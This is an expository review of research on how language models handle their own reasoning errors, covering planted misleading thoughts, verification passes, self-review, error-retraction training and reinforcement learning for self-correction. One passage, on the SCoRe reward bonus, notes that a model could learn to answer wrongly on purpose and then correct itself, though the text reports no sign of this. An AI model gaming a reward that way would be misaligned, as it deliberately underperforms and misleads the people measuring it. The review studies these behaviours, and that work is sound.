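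Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed unhelpful text at the start of a model's chain of thought and let it continue. Some of this text was a complete wrong solution to the same question, written by a 1.5B model. Some was a solution to a slightly altered question or to an unrelated one, either whole or cut to 10%, 33% or 66% of its length. The rest was rambling with no content. They tested five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding. Every kind of text lowered accuracy, with a relative drop of 92% in the worst case.

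Telling the models in advance to watch for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text helped more. When the planted text was a complete solution that was wrong or answered the altered question, this phrase raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but the models still reached at most about half the accuracy they had without planted text.

Larger models were not more resistant to short pieces of unrelated text. After the first 10% of a solution to an unrelated question, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other families of models showed a similar pattern. Yet the large models could nearly always tell that such text was about a different question when Yang and colleagues asked them directly. The scores reflect distraction by unrelated text, so they don't show that larger models are worse at correcting their own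 errors.

Yang and colleagues also read 30 cases in which the 70B model failed after short unrelated text. In 29 of them, the model stopped to recheck its work, but it checked only its current line of reasoning and kept answering the wrong question.

### A recheck that cannot fail

One of the wrong solutions that Yang and colleagues planted concerns a polynomial p(x) of degree 5. For each whole number n from 2 to 7, p(n) = n/(n² − 1), and the task is to find p(8). The right answer is 3/56, but the solution ends by declaring that its result of 1/9 can be trusted. The paper prints only the beginning and end of this solution. A single mistake would give exactly 1/9, though, and this made-up trace shows how a model could make it and then miss it:

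| Made-up trace | Comment |
|---|---|
| Let q(x) = (x² − 1)p(x) − x. It is zero at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. | Correct. |
| So q(x) = c(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)(x − 6)(x − 7), where c is a constant. | This is the mistake. q has degree 7, so c should be an expression of the form ax + b. |
| At x = 1, q is −1 and the product is 720, so c = −1/720. | This follows from the mistake. |
| At x = 8, the product is 720 again, so 63p(8) − 8 = −1 and p(8) = 1/9. | This is the first answer. |
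| Wait, let me check. At x = 2, the formula gives 3p(2) − 2 = 0, so p(2) = 2/3, as required. The other five values work too. | The product is zero at all six points, so this check would pass whatever c was. |
| So p(8) = 1/9 is correct. | The model returns to its first answer. |

The recheck's arithmetic is right, but it uses the formula that contains the mistake. Trying x = −1 would have exposed the problem, because q(−1) has to be 1 and the formula gives −28. The steps after the mistake are valid reasoning from a false premise, so they are not snowballed claims.

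### Mistakes that end in the right answer

Studies of failed solutions can't show how often models recover from mistakes, because a solution in which the model corrects its mistake usually reaches the right answer and is left out of the sample. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 100 solutions and corrects it in 60. A researcher who collects only wrong answers will see the other 40 and conclude that the model never recovers, and would conclude the same if the model had corrected its mistake in 5 solutions or in 95.

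Zhu and colleagues built this problem into their definition, since a mistake that the model corrects doesn't keep it from the right answer. A successful solution in their paper contains such a mistake. With GUARD switched on, the model had to subtract 4 × 1521 × 1269 from 18,610,596. It gave the product as 7,718,596 instead of 7,720,596, and so got 10,892,000. It then wrote "Wait", changed the result to the correct 1089 × 10,000, and solved the problem without ever finding the faulty multiplication.

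Some studies favour problems the model can do, which could make recovery from an error look easier than it is. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, plants errors only in solutions whose final answers were right.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues considered finding every mistake in ordinary solutions, both correct and incorrect, and counting how many the model corrects, but decided that the mistakes were too hard to detect or even define.

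Chen and colleagues labeled both right and wrong solutions, and their counts put rough limits on the recovery rate. GLM-4.7 marked a trap in 3,639 solutions. Of these, 406 reached the right final answer even though GLM-4.7 labeled the model as never having escaped the trap. At least 143 others must also have ended correctly. For example, only the smallest model failed on 140 of the problems, so at most 140 solutions to those problems were wrong. But 231 solutions to those problems contained traps, so at least 91 of these were right.

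The upper limit comes from the four models' 2,050 right answers. At least 771 of those solutions had no trap, so at most 1,279 had one. Between 15% and 35% of the solutions with traps therefore ended in the right answer.

The 406 solutions are doubtful because a trap that the model never escapes should normally lead to a wrong answer, so GLM-4.7 may have marked harmless steps as traps. Without those solutions, the range is 4% to 27%. The rate on ordinary problems is probably higher, since this set excludes every problem that all four models solved.

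In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions, both right and wrong, from each of eight thinking models. They used another model to find every point where the solver had reached a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next one in the same chain of thought. More than 90% of the time, the solver kept its answer or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one. Most models changed a wrong answer to a right one in less than 2% of cases.

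That 2% is not a recovery rate either, because many of the answers were already right. The change in accuracy is more useful. Reasoning after the first answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and used 17% to 48% of the tokens. If 70% of a model's first answers were right, that gain would mean a net correction of about 5% to 12% of its wrong first answers.

Kang and colleagues did not count mistakes that a model corrected before its first answer. Models may therefore fix a fair number of wrong steps before answering but seldom give up an answer once they have written it.

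## Checking the draft with separate questions

A model that seldom abandons an answer on its own may do so if a program makes it check. A *verification pass* is a step in which a model checks claims in its draft before giving a final answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It corrects errors using the separate check that Zhang and colleagues used to expose snowballed claims.

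The same model carries out all four steps:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes short questions that test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer, using the draft and the answers from step 3.

In one example, ChatGPT had to name politicians born in New York, and its draft listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The check used a separate question about each politician's birthplace. The answers were Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg, so the final list kept only Trump.

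These questions ask where someone was born, rather than whether they were born in New York. The wording matters because ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggested. It correctly gave Fumio Kishida's date of birth as July 29, 1957, but said yes when asked whether he was born on July 27.

A badly chosen question can also lead to a true statement being removed. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the comparison step with a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The check question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and they count the answer, 1836, as inconsistent with the draft. But both dates are right, because the secession and the annexation were different events.

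### With the draft in view and without it

The researchers tried several ways of having the model answer the questions. In the *joint* version, the model plans and answers them in one prompt, with the draft in the context. In the *two-step* version, it answers them in a new prompt without the draft. The *factored* version gives each question its own prompt. For biographies, they also tried adding a step to the factored version in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks any conflict.

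They tested these versions on Llama 65B. The easier list questions asked for people of a certain profession born in a certain city, and the harder ones asked for things like Mexican animated horror films. The table gives the share of correct items in the lists and of correct facts in the biographies.

| Method | Easier lists | Harder lists | Biographies | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
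| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint (draft in view) | 29% | 15% | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Two-step (draft hidden) | 36% | 21% | – | – |
| Factored (draft hidden) | 32% | 22% | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | – | – | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks, which fits the idea that a model tends to repeat a mistake in its context. But on the easier lists, more than half of the gain came with the draft still visible, and in biographies the largest single gain came from the explicit comparison.

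The method works mostly by deleting parts of the draft. The averages for the 56 easier questions imply that the drafts contained about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones. The joint version left about 23 right and 55 wrong, and the two-step version left 21 right and 38 wrong. Hiding the draft removed about 17 more wrong names, but both versions also removed around a third of the right ones. The results were better for biographies. With the comparison step, wrong facts per biography fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while right ones fell only from 9.3 to 8.8.

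Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but that Llama answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. To write the list, the model has to think of people who fit, while to answer a question it only has to give one fact about a person already named. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if the draft had no influence on the model.

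A separate question can expose a false claim only if the model answers differently when the question is asked on its own. That is also the third condition for a snowballed claim, so the method should suit such claims well. But the model also has to remove any conclusions it based on the false claim. If "13 × 745 = 9677" fails its check, for example, the statement that 9677 is not prime has to go too. The model has to make these changes with the draft back in its context, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested sometimes rejected a draft and then wrote something similar.

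### Reviews that lower accuracy

A simpler approach is to show a model its whole answer and ask it to look for problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, then answered again with the review in its prompt. It got no outside information about whether it was right.

| Model | School maths, first answer | One review | Two reviews | Common sense, first answer | One review | Two reviews |
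|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so a four-point drop is eight questions. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but no model scored higher after a review than it did with its first answers.

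In one math problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When told to find problems with its answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake. It then multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15 instead of 30 and changed the answer to $37.50.

This looks a lot like snowballing in reverse. The instruction implied that there was a problem, and the model generated a claim of a mistake before finding one, then produced bad arithmetic to support the claim. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also scored lower after a neutral instruction that the answer might be correct or incorrect.

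Earlier studies had reported large gains from this kind of review. Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop reviewing, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose from 75.8 to 89.7.

### Why the results differ

Huang and colleagues always left the old answer in view, while the better versions of Chain-of-Verification hid it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) shows that hiding the answer matters less for reasoning. Eight open models checked their own solutions to mathematics, science and common-sense problems. They caught 59% of wrong solutions when they answered separate questions without seeing the solution, and 55% when they reviewed the full solution. They accepted right solutions equally often either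 way.

The more important difference is probably whether the task splits into facts that a model can check one at a time. A model can check Clinton's birthplace without knowing anyone else's, but a step in a calculation usually depends on the steps before it. A question about that step therefore either includes any earlier mistakes or requires the model to redo much of the problem. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, found that checking a solution often takes nearly as much knowledge as producing one. Across five non-thinking models, reviews made 342 answers worse and 233 better.

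Checking also improves scores more easily on lists than on maths problems, because deleting a wrong name is enough to raise the share of names that are correct, while a wrong maths answer has to be replaced with a better one.

How much a check can help depends on how many errors the draft contains. GPT-4 started with 95.5% of the maths problems right, so a perfect review could add only 4.5 points, while changing one in twenty right answers to wrong ones would lower the score by 4.8. By contrast, 83% of the entries in Llama's easier lists were wrong, which left far more errors for a check to find.

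### Newer models

Models from 2026 can still be better at checking facts than at recalling them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it got half of them right. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If the model wrote down its own scores and kept only those it then accepted, these rates would make 87% of the remaining scores correct:

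0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.87

That is optimistic, because the researchers made up the false scores, and a model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes. More reasoning did not close the gap between checking and recalling, but the gap nearly disappeared for facts that are widely written about.

The finding that reviewing an answer lowers accuracy has held up less well. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had newer models revise their answers with the old ones in view. One task was to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list of logical conditions holds. Such a combination is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

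The gains were smaller and less consistent on tasks that are harder to check. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. On expert-level exam questions, its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it abandoned more than three quarters of its original right answers. That looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing an answer with answering again from scratch, so part of the improvement on other tasks may also come from having a second try.

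A new session does not by itself make a model a better reviewer. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code and text that contained 150 planted errors. It found 27% of the errors in a new session and 28% in a session that contained the conversation behind the work. A second review in that same session found 23%. Unlike a factored check, the review in the new session still had the whole draft in context, including its errors.

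### Errors that come back every time

About 38 of the 165 wrong names on the easier lists survived the two-step check. Some probably survived because the model gave the same wrong birthplace again. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated errors like these, calling an error *self-consistent* if a model gave the same wrong answer under greedy decoding and in all 15 sampled attempts. In larger Qwen and Llama models, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

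Comparing repeated answers can't expose an error that appears in all of them. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was tested on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For these self-consistent errors, it identified the wrong answer only 36% to 54% of the time, where chance is 50%, compared with 82% to 92% for other errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, at 53% to 75%. So the same model can catch some of these errors when asked a different question, but not reliably.

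A different model is more likely to detect a self-consistent error. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it read the answer. Combining this classifier with one for the first model improved detection in every model they tested.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found a similar advantage when one model reviews another's work. A model reviewing its own answers caught the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers and produced no significant gain. It made 6.6 rejections for each answer that improved, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. Self-review did little damage only because the model kept its original answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections.

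### Forcing a review into a fixed form

If free-form reviews lead models to invent problems, a stricter format might help. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-8B explain its failed attempts at questions that require facts from more than one passage. A program blocked any token that didn't fit the required form, so the model had to choose one of five types of error and state a rule for avoiding it before it could try the question again.

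The model solved 38 of 100 questions this way, compared with 50 when it could write its explanation freely. The form ensured that the model's diagnosis was valid, but not that it was correct. In 96 of the 100 first reviews, the model blamed the formatting of its answer, and in 58 cases it repeated the same formatting error until it ran out of attempts.

The difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Zhou had picked 55 of the questions because free-form reviews had solved them before, which favours the free-form method. Since "formatting" was one of the five choices, a form without that choice might have produced fewer useless diagnoses.

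### Checking a number before anyone builds on it

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies a pipeline of four models in which each works from the previous one's output. The first extracts figures from company accounts, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews the report without seeing the accounts.

In one example, the first model gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The third writes that supply chain disruptions caused "significant cost headwinds", and the fourth approves the report, calling it well reasoned.

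Anyone with the accounts can check the $71.2 billion by looking up one number. To check the 8.3%, they need the figures for two years and a calculation. The phrase about headwinds doesn't correspond to any single number, and it agrees with everything else in the report. Yet the error has reversed the conclusion. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies about $65.7 billion the year before, so with the true figure, costs would have fallen by 4%. (The 8.3% follows correctly from the wrong number, so it is not a snowballed claim.)

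Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the first model's output. With no checks, 60.7% of them reached the final report. A single check at the end reduced this to 58.4%, and checks after each of the first three stages reduced it to 16.2%.

Timing does not explain all of that difference. The checks between stages passed corrections to the next model, but no model came after the final check to fix the errors it reported, so that check could hardly have lowered the survival rate. The checker was a program that compared numbers with reference values, so the result doesn't show that a model could do the job as well.

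A separate test supports early checking more directly. GPT-4o, without access to the accounts, spotted 72.0% of the planted errors in the first model's output and 50.9% in the final report. Even this comparison overstates how much harder the errors became to spot, since some of the wrong numbers had probably dropped out of the text by the final report.

The same problem affects Singh and Pawar's claim that 89.3% of errors escape a check on the written report. The check flagged 10.7% of the original 346 errors, but earlier corrections had left only 24.6% of them in the text, so it caught roughly two fifths of the remaining errors.

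In 87 of the 266 cases where the early checks caught an error, the wrong number disappeared but the right one never replaced it. The early checks also lowered the reports' scores for internal consistency. Most of the benefit came from the first check, made before any model had used the numbers. It flagged 75.4% of the errors, compared with 76.9% for all three checks together.

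## Training models to take back a mistake

The checks in the last section all need a program or a prompt to start them. Training could instead teach a model to *backtrack*, which means withdrawing an earlier step while it is writing and continuing from just before that step.

Published text contains few examples of writers taking back a mistake, because people who notice an error in an article they are writing delete it, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*. Even so, *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that as pretraining went on, the OLMo-2 models pointed out their own errors more often and, on one task, also began to correct a few.

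### Adding mistakes to the training text

Ye and colleagues pretrained models on word problems written by a program. Each problem describes how some quantities depend on others. The arithmetic is easy, so models usually fail by starting on a quantity before finding the ones it depends on. In a made-up example, a school has 4 dance studios, 3 more film studios than dance studios, and twice as many backpacks as film studios. A solution has to find the number of film studios before the number of backpacks.

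The researchers used a program to add this kind of mistake to the solutions. Before each step, with a chosen probability, it inserted the opening words of a step that could not be done yet, followed by a retraction token. In the school example, the solution would start to define the number of backpacks, retract that, and define the number of film studios instead. The program could insert several mistakes in a row, so a probability of 50% meant an average of one mistake per correct step (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1).

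All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose training data contained more mistakes were trained on fewer problems. The last column below gives results for problems from one dataset that take 23 operations to solve. The training problems from that dataset took at most 15.

| Chance of a mistake before each step | Average accuracy | 23-operation problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | 78.3% |
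| 5% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 94.5% |

The models mostly did not learn to make the mistakes. At 20%, they retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation in their training text. Excluding the wrong words from the prediction training made almost no difference.

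Each retraction in the training text also teaches the model which quantities cannot be computed yet, so some of the gain may come from better first choices rather than from retracting mistakes. Blocking the retraction token during a test would show how much.

### Registering an error and fixing it

Ye and colleagues also examined models trained only on correct solutions. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell whether the model treated a quantity as ready to be calculated. Just after the model named a quantity, the probe was right about 99% of the time overall, but when the model had named one too early, the probe detected the error about 60% of the time. The lower figure would be expected if models tend to make mistakes when their internal state is also wrong. An earlier paper in the series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2024),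 found that many errors arise this way, and that a probe can detect some of them before the model writes its first step.

Whenever the probe indicated a mistake, the researchers had a program delete the last sentence and make the model write another, up to ten times per solution. On one set of 23-operation problems, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% for a model pretrained on retractions. Deleting the mistake removes it from the context, but the model then relies on chance to choose better. Ye and colleagues suspect that correcting an error is harder than detecting it because the model must revise its internal calculations.

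Light fine-tuning did not teach this skill either. The researchers took a model pretrained on correct solutions and trained a small set of added parameters on text with 20% mistakes. Average accuracy, which was 91.8% before this training, ranged from 85.2% to 92.9% afterward, depending on how many parameters they added. Training all the parameters raised accuracy to 96.9% but took as much text as the original pretraining. Tsui had more success with only about 5,000 examples of reasoning, perhaps because Llama had already seen some corrections in its pretraining text.

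In all of Ye and colleagues' examples, the retraction comes before the solution uses the wrong step. Training on these examples could stop snowballing before it starts, but it gives a model no practice in abandoning an error it has already defended.

### Rewarding a better second attempt

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained models to correct a finished answer. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve maths problems, told it there might be an error in each solution, and asked it to rewrite them. Before any extra training, its second attempts were much worse than its first.

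The researchers tried supervised training on examples of corrections before developing their own method, SCoRe. The last two columns give shares of all the test problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
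| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

One reason supervised training failed is that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. As training went on, the model corrected more of the original model's wrong answers but fewer of its own new ones. Nam and colleagues similarly found that training on planted mistakes helped little in live conversations.

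The model can also do well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, which Kumar and colleagues call *behaviour collapse*. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts also led to this.

SCoRe tries to prevent both problems with two stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model works on its own current mistakes. In the first stage, only a correct second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can therefore improve its score only by correcting. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for improving on the first:

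bonus = α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

With α = 2, for example, the total rewards are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 3 |
| right | right | 2 | 2 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus makes a wrong answer followed by a right one earn more than two right answers, so a model might learn to get the first answer wrong on purpose and then correct it. The results show no sign of this. First attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus, while second attempts were right 64.4% of the time with it and 62.6% without it.

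SCoRe helped mainly by teaching the model not to change right answers. Before training, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The trained model still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts reached 61.8%. Self-correction scored 2.6 points higher but generated about twice as much text. In programming, where Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, the second attempt added more, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. Self-correction also helped when the model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem. Taking the most common answer added 7.4 points when all 32 were separate attempts, and 10.5 when half of them were corrections of the other half.

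### Backtracking learned from final answers

The training in *DeepSeek-R1* did not ask for corrections at all. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a formula turned each answer's reward r into a score relative to the others:

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training favours the high-scoring answers. A chain of thought that goes wrong, backtracks and recovers gets the same reward as one that is right throughout, whereas one that keeps its mistake to the end gets none. Backtracking should therefore become more common if it leads to right answers. But training also reinforces a pointless "wait" if the final answer happens to be right.

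During training, the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI takes this as a sign that the model learned new forms of reflection at particular stages. However, the company also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and answers became much longer then, which may explain part of the rise.

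In DeepSeek-AI's best-known example, the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again. The printed lines before the interruption are correct, and the model then repeats the same steps, so the example shows it rechecking its work but not taking back a mistake.

The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the starting model. According to *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Qwen-2.5-3B, which already checked its work and backtracked, improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, which did not. After Llama was trained on text containing these behaviours, its gains were comparable to Qwen's.

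### One long search or many short attempts

Several later methods return to explicit retractions. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model to write a backtracking token when it has left the correct path. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses formal logic solvers to find wrong steps and builds about 6,000 training examples, keeping a wrong step only if everything before it was right. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) adjusts the amount of backtracking in the training text.

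Backtracking makes answers longer, so a fair comparison must give the alternative the same amount of computation. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, made this comparison on Sudoku and on CountDown, which is like the Game of 24 but with varying targets. They trained small models from scratch. Some learned from complete written searches, including dead ends, and wrote a single search of up to 4,096 tokens. Others learned only from the correct solutions in those searches and made many separate attempts. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

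With equal compute, separate attempts did better on CountDown and backtracking did better on Sudoku. A CountDown solution has only three operations, so starting again takes little compute. The Sudoku puzzles had about 60 empty cells, and starting again discards every cell the model has already filled in correctly.

The quality of the training searches also mattered. The program that wrote them solved 98% of the Sudoku puzzles but only 57% of the CountDown ones. The CountDown model copied the program's way of searching, and making the model larger did not help. When it was trained on searches that left out one intermediate step, it did about as well as separate attempts, so some of the extra writing had been unnecessary.

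After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of CountDown puzzles with 4,096 tokens, more than the program it had learned from. The other model solved about 42% on a single attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra attempts helped little.

Both puzzles favour separate attempts in one respect, because it is easy to check whether an attempt has succeeded. When nobody can check the answers, having one right answer among many is much less useful.

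### Does the backtracking correct anything?

A model might learn the phrases of self-correction without correcting much. Kang and colleagues, who found that thinking models seldom change an answer once they have reached it, tested this by training two ordinary models on long solutions. They made versions of the training data that cut each solution off after an answer had appeared once, twice, and so on up to six times, and kept the total amount of text the same. Training on the longest solutions instead of the shortest raised accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and the reasoning after the first answer for only 0.3, although that reasoning had grown by 5,636 tokens per problem.

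They also varied the share of training solutions that contained a real correction, from none to all. This had no clear effect on how often the models followed a wrong answer with a right one, which stayed at about 4% to 6%. Reinforcement learning similarly improved the first answers of two other models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but increased the contribution of later reasoning by at most 0.3 points.

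Some of the reasoning after a model's first answer helps. When a program stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, responses were 30% shorter, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The program may sometimes have stopped the model in the wrong place.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) offers evidence from models that reason without writing out their steps, and so have no phrases to imitate. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest.

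d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, reach a more negative conclusion. They trained three small models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o mark solutions that changed strategy midway. Such changes appeared in 6.3% of more than a million solutions and did not become more common with training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, solutions with a change were right 2.6% of the time and those without 16.4%.

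That comparison is misleading, because more than 80% of the changes came from a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. On maths alone, the figures were 14% and 33%, and the gap shrank to about 8 points after the researchers adjusted for which problem the model was solving. A model may also change strategy because its attempt is already failing. On crossword clues, solutions with a change were right more often than those without. The training also lasted no more than 1,000 steps, whereas the surge of "wait" in DeepSeek's model came after 8,000.

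When and how often a model backtracks may matter more than whether it backtracks at all. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), which examines 6,000 chains of thought from Qwen3-8B, treats occasional corrections as healthy and repeated bursts of them late in the reasoning as a warning sign.

### Giving up right answers

Models that reconsider more may also abandon more right answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider each maths problem and answer it again. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so the same rates would lower the score of a model that was usually right.

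SCoRe shows that training can make such losses rare, but poor training examples can do harm. Ye and colleagues tried a simpler way of adding mistakes, in which the program copied the opening of a later step from the same solution without checking whether that step was already possible, so some of the retracted steps were fine. A model trained without retractions had an average accuracy of 91.8%. Adding the copied steps at a rate of 10% raised this to 95.5%, but adding them at 50% lowered it to 74.6%. Genuine mistakes at a rate of 50% had raised it to 97.5%.

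## Which explanations fit the experiments

Training can make a model retract more of its mistakes, but that doesn't show why it defended them. Researchers have offered four main explanations: self-delusion, exposure bias, the continuation of a pattern, and a learned preference for consistency. Several could be true at once, but they make different predictions.

### Self-delusion with every fact in view

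A self-deluded model treats its own words as if they came from an expert who knew the answer. Ortega and colleagues show that this does no harm to an ideal reasoner that already has all the information the expert had.

The flight questions look like a counterexample. The prompt listed every flight, yet 417 of GPT-4's 442 wrong answers relied on flights that it rejected when checking them separately. An ideal reasoner would have worked out from the list that no route existed, and writing "Yes" could not have changed that conclusion.

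But GPT-4 had to write its first word after a single pass through the network, and it may not have finished the search by then. People who write "Yes, there is a route" have usually found one first. The result of the search can therefore play the part of the hidden information. It follows from the prompt, but the model doesn't have it yet. (The calculation about 9677 relied on the same idea, since the number itself settles whether it is prime.)

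Suppose the people who answer such questions are right 95% of the time. If the model gives a route a probability of 0.5, writing "Yes" raises that to 0.95. If it has already written out most of the search and gives a route a probability of only 0.01, writing "Yes" raises it to

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

In that case, it would also write "Yes" only about 6% of the time.

Ortega and colleagues argue that the bias remains however powerful the model is, and Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model trained on more of the same data would still have it. But if the missing piece is a computation, the theory predicts that a model can remove the delusion by writing out its steps first, without any new information. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's errors fell from 1,251 to 58 when they told it to think step by step.

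A model can also finish a computation while it writes later words. By the time GPT-4 wrote that a flight went from K to G, it had made many more passes through the network, and checking a list of twelve flights for one of them takes little computation. Self-delusion can explain why GPT-4 kept answering as if a route existed, but not why it named a false flight when it could have checked the list. No combination of listed flights could complete the route, so GPT-4 had to either invent one or retract its "Yes", and published text contains few examples of writers retracting a word they have just written. A model without self-delusion might therefore have written the same false flight.

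Gemma's tendency to keep its own visible answers is harder to explain this way. The tendency was about as strong when the prompt listed all the latitudes, and it disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the answers to another model. If Gemma had mistaken its own answers for those of an informed stranger, it should also have kept the answers attributed to another model, unless the warning about that model's accuracy made it less likely to do so.

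### Exposure bias and the compounding bound

According to the exposure-bias explanation, errors snowball because a model is trained only on text that people wrote. Once it makes a mistake, its context no longer resembles its training text, so it is more likely to make another.

The worst case comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns from records of an expert's actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a program that errs with probability ε per step in the situations an expert encounters. Over T steps on its own, the program can make as many as T²ε mistakes.

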